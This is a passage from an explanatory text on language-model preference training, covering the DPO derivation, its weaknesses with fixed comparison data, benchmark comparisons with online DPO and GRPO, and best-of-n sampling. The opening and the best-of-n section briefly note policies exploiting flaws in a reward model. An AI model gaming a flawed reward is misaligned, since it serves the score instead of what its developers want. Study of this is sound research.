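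Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that an exact gradient amplifies any flaw in the reward model. This is plausible, since the gradient points towards the small change that would raise the score most. However, they did not test whether a policy gradient would have exploited the same reward model more slowly.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty and solve it for the reward:

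$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute the constant $Z(x)$, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two completions of the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, which cancels:

$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_c \mid x)}{\rho(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_r \mid x)}{\rho(y_r \mid x)}$$

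The three-completion example confirms this. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy raised the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.708 and lowered that of A from 0.5 to 0.239. The logarithm of the new probability divided by the old is 1.26 for C and −0.74 for A. Both are below the true rewards of 3 and 1 by $\log Z$, which is 1.74. They still differ by 2, as the true rewards do.

The loss for fitting a reward model then becomes a loss for the policy:

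$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\rho(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\rho(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

Both completions are fixed texts from the dataset, so ordinary backpropagation works without sampling. Training needs only the policy and the reference model, not a separate reward model or a critic. The policy acts as its own reward model, with an implicit reward of $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \rho)$.

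Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen completion and lowers that of the rejected one. The gradient is scaled by $\beta$ and by the probability, under the implicit reward, that the rejected completion is preferred. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is 0 and that probability is one half. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the chosen completion's probability and halving the rejected one's then lowers the loss only from 0.693 to 0.626.

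Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any Bradley-Terry reward up to an added constant for each prompt, so the change of variables loses no generality in principle. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, they report that DPO controlled sentiment better than PPO and matched or beat it on summarization and dialogue.

### What training on a fixed set of comparisons loses

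DPO's equivalence with reinforcement learning concerns the best possible policy, but a real dataset covers only a tiny share of the possible completions. The DPO loss depends on the relative probability of two completions and doesn't directly restrict any others. For example, the loss falls if the policy halves the probability of the chosen completion and cuts that of the rejected one to a quarter. The lost probability goes to completions that nobody compared. A separate reward model could score those completions once the policy began to generate them, but ordinary DPO never samples from the policy.

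DPO also cannot use an arbitrary reward. Scores from a reward model or an answer checker first have to be converted into pairs of a better and a worse completion, which discards the size of the difference in score.

Having the policy act as its own reward model can also hurt. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which the true reward is sparse (it depends on few features) and shows that RLHF needs far fewer comparisons than DPO to learn a useful reward. In other cases, DPO or its online version can do better, depending on what the reward model and the policy cannot represent.

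*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that explicit preference models judged newly generated samples more accurately than DPO's implicit one. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes work by Tang and others in which policies trained offline were better at telling good answers from bad ones but worse at writing good ones. Larger models did not close that gap.

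### Controlled comparisons with reinforcement learning

DPO can use fresh samples if developers add a reward model again. In online DPO, the policy writes several completions, the reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used this to separate the effect of the loss from the effect of fresh samples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on requests from real ChatGPT users, with the same open reward model for every method. The table shows results on two tests of how well a model follows instructions, with language models as judges:

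| | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, sampling model updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples mattered much more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Online DPO scored highest with GPT-4 as the judge, but GRPO scored highest on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, so neither is clearly better. On math problems with an answer checker, offline DPO raised accuracy on one test from 47.4% to 53.7%, while all the methods with newer samples, including GRPO, scored between 57.2% and 58.9%. Samples up to 100 updates old still worked on the math problems, so a training program can generate much of its text in large parallel batches.

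Online DPO simplifies the RLHF pipeline only slightly. It avoids the critic and the policy gradient, but still generates text during training and depends on a reward model.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, using shared code and data. With a Qwen 2.5 model of 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO solved 58.0% of the problems, fine-tuning on worked solutions 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. With 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead of GRPO. Li did not run reinforcement learning on models larger than these. On a harder math test, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5 billion parameters. None of the 19 modifications of DPO that Li tested was significantly better than the original. The study scored methods on correct answers, so its results may not hold for human preferences.

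Offline DPO sometimes outperforms GRPO. In *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model wrote plans for an agent to follow. The agent succeeded on 21% of tasks with a planner trained by DPO and 18% with one trained by GRPO. The paper suggests that comparing plans suits this task because the size of the reward varies between instructions. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because GRPO already corrects for such variation by comparing each reward with others for the same prompt. The difference is also small.

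### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ completions, uses the reward model without training the policy. The method needs no gradient, so the scorer can be anything that ranks texts, and developers can use the method even with a model whose parameters they cannot change.

In the three-completion example, C has a reward of 3 and a probability of 0.2. The program returns C whenever at least one sample is C, which happens with probability $1 - 0.8^n$:

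| Samples | Probability of returning C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 2.66 |
| 16 | 0.97 | 2.94 |

The gains from increasing $n$ shrink quickly. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 samples is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.24 above. The method can also return only completions that the policy already writes, whereas policy gradient training gradually makes rare good completions more common. And if the reward model is wrong, a large $n$ favors completions that the model scores too highly, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton found.

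Best-of-$n$ requires extra computation for every answer, while training requires it only once. With $n = 16$, a 500-token answer means generating 8,000 tokens and running the reward model 16 times. The user also cannot start reading until the program has finished and scored all the candidates. After about 133,000 answers, the 15 extra completions per answer would add up to the 2 million completions in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly, but for someone who needs a few hundred good answers, training may never save as much computation as it uses.

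Developers can move the extra computation from inference to training by fine-tuning the policy on the selected completions with the ordinary next-token loss. The policy then learns to write in one attempt the kind of completion that previously had to be selected from several, and developers can repeat the process with new samples. This is similar to REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for the selected completion and 0 for the others, so there is no sharp boundary between selecting good completions and reinforcement learning.
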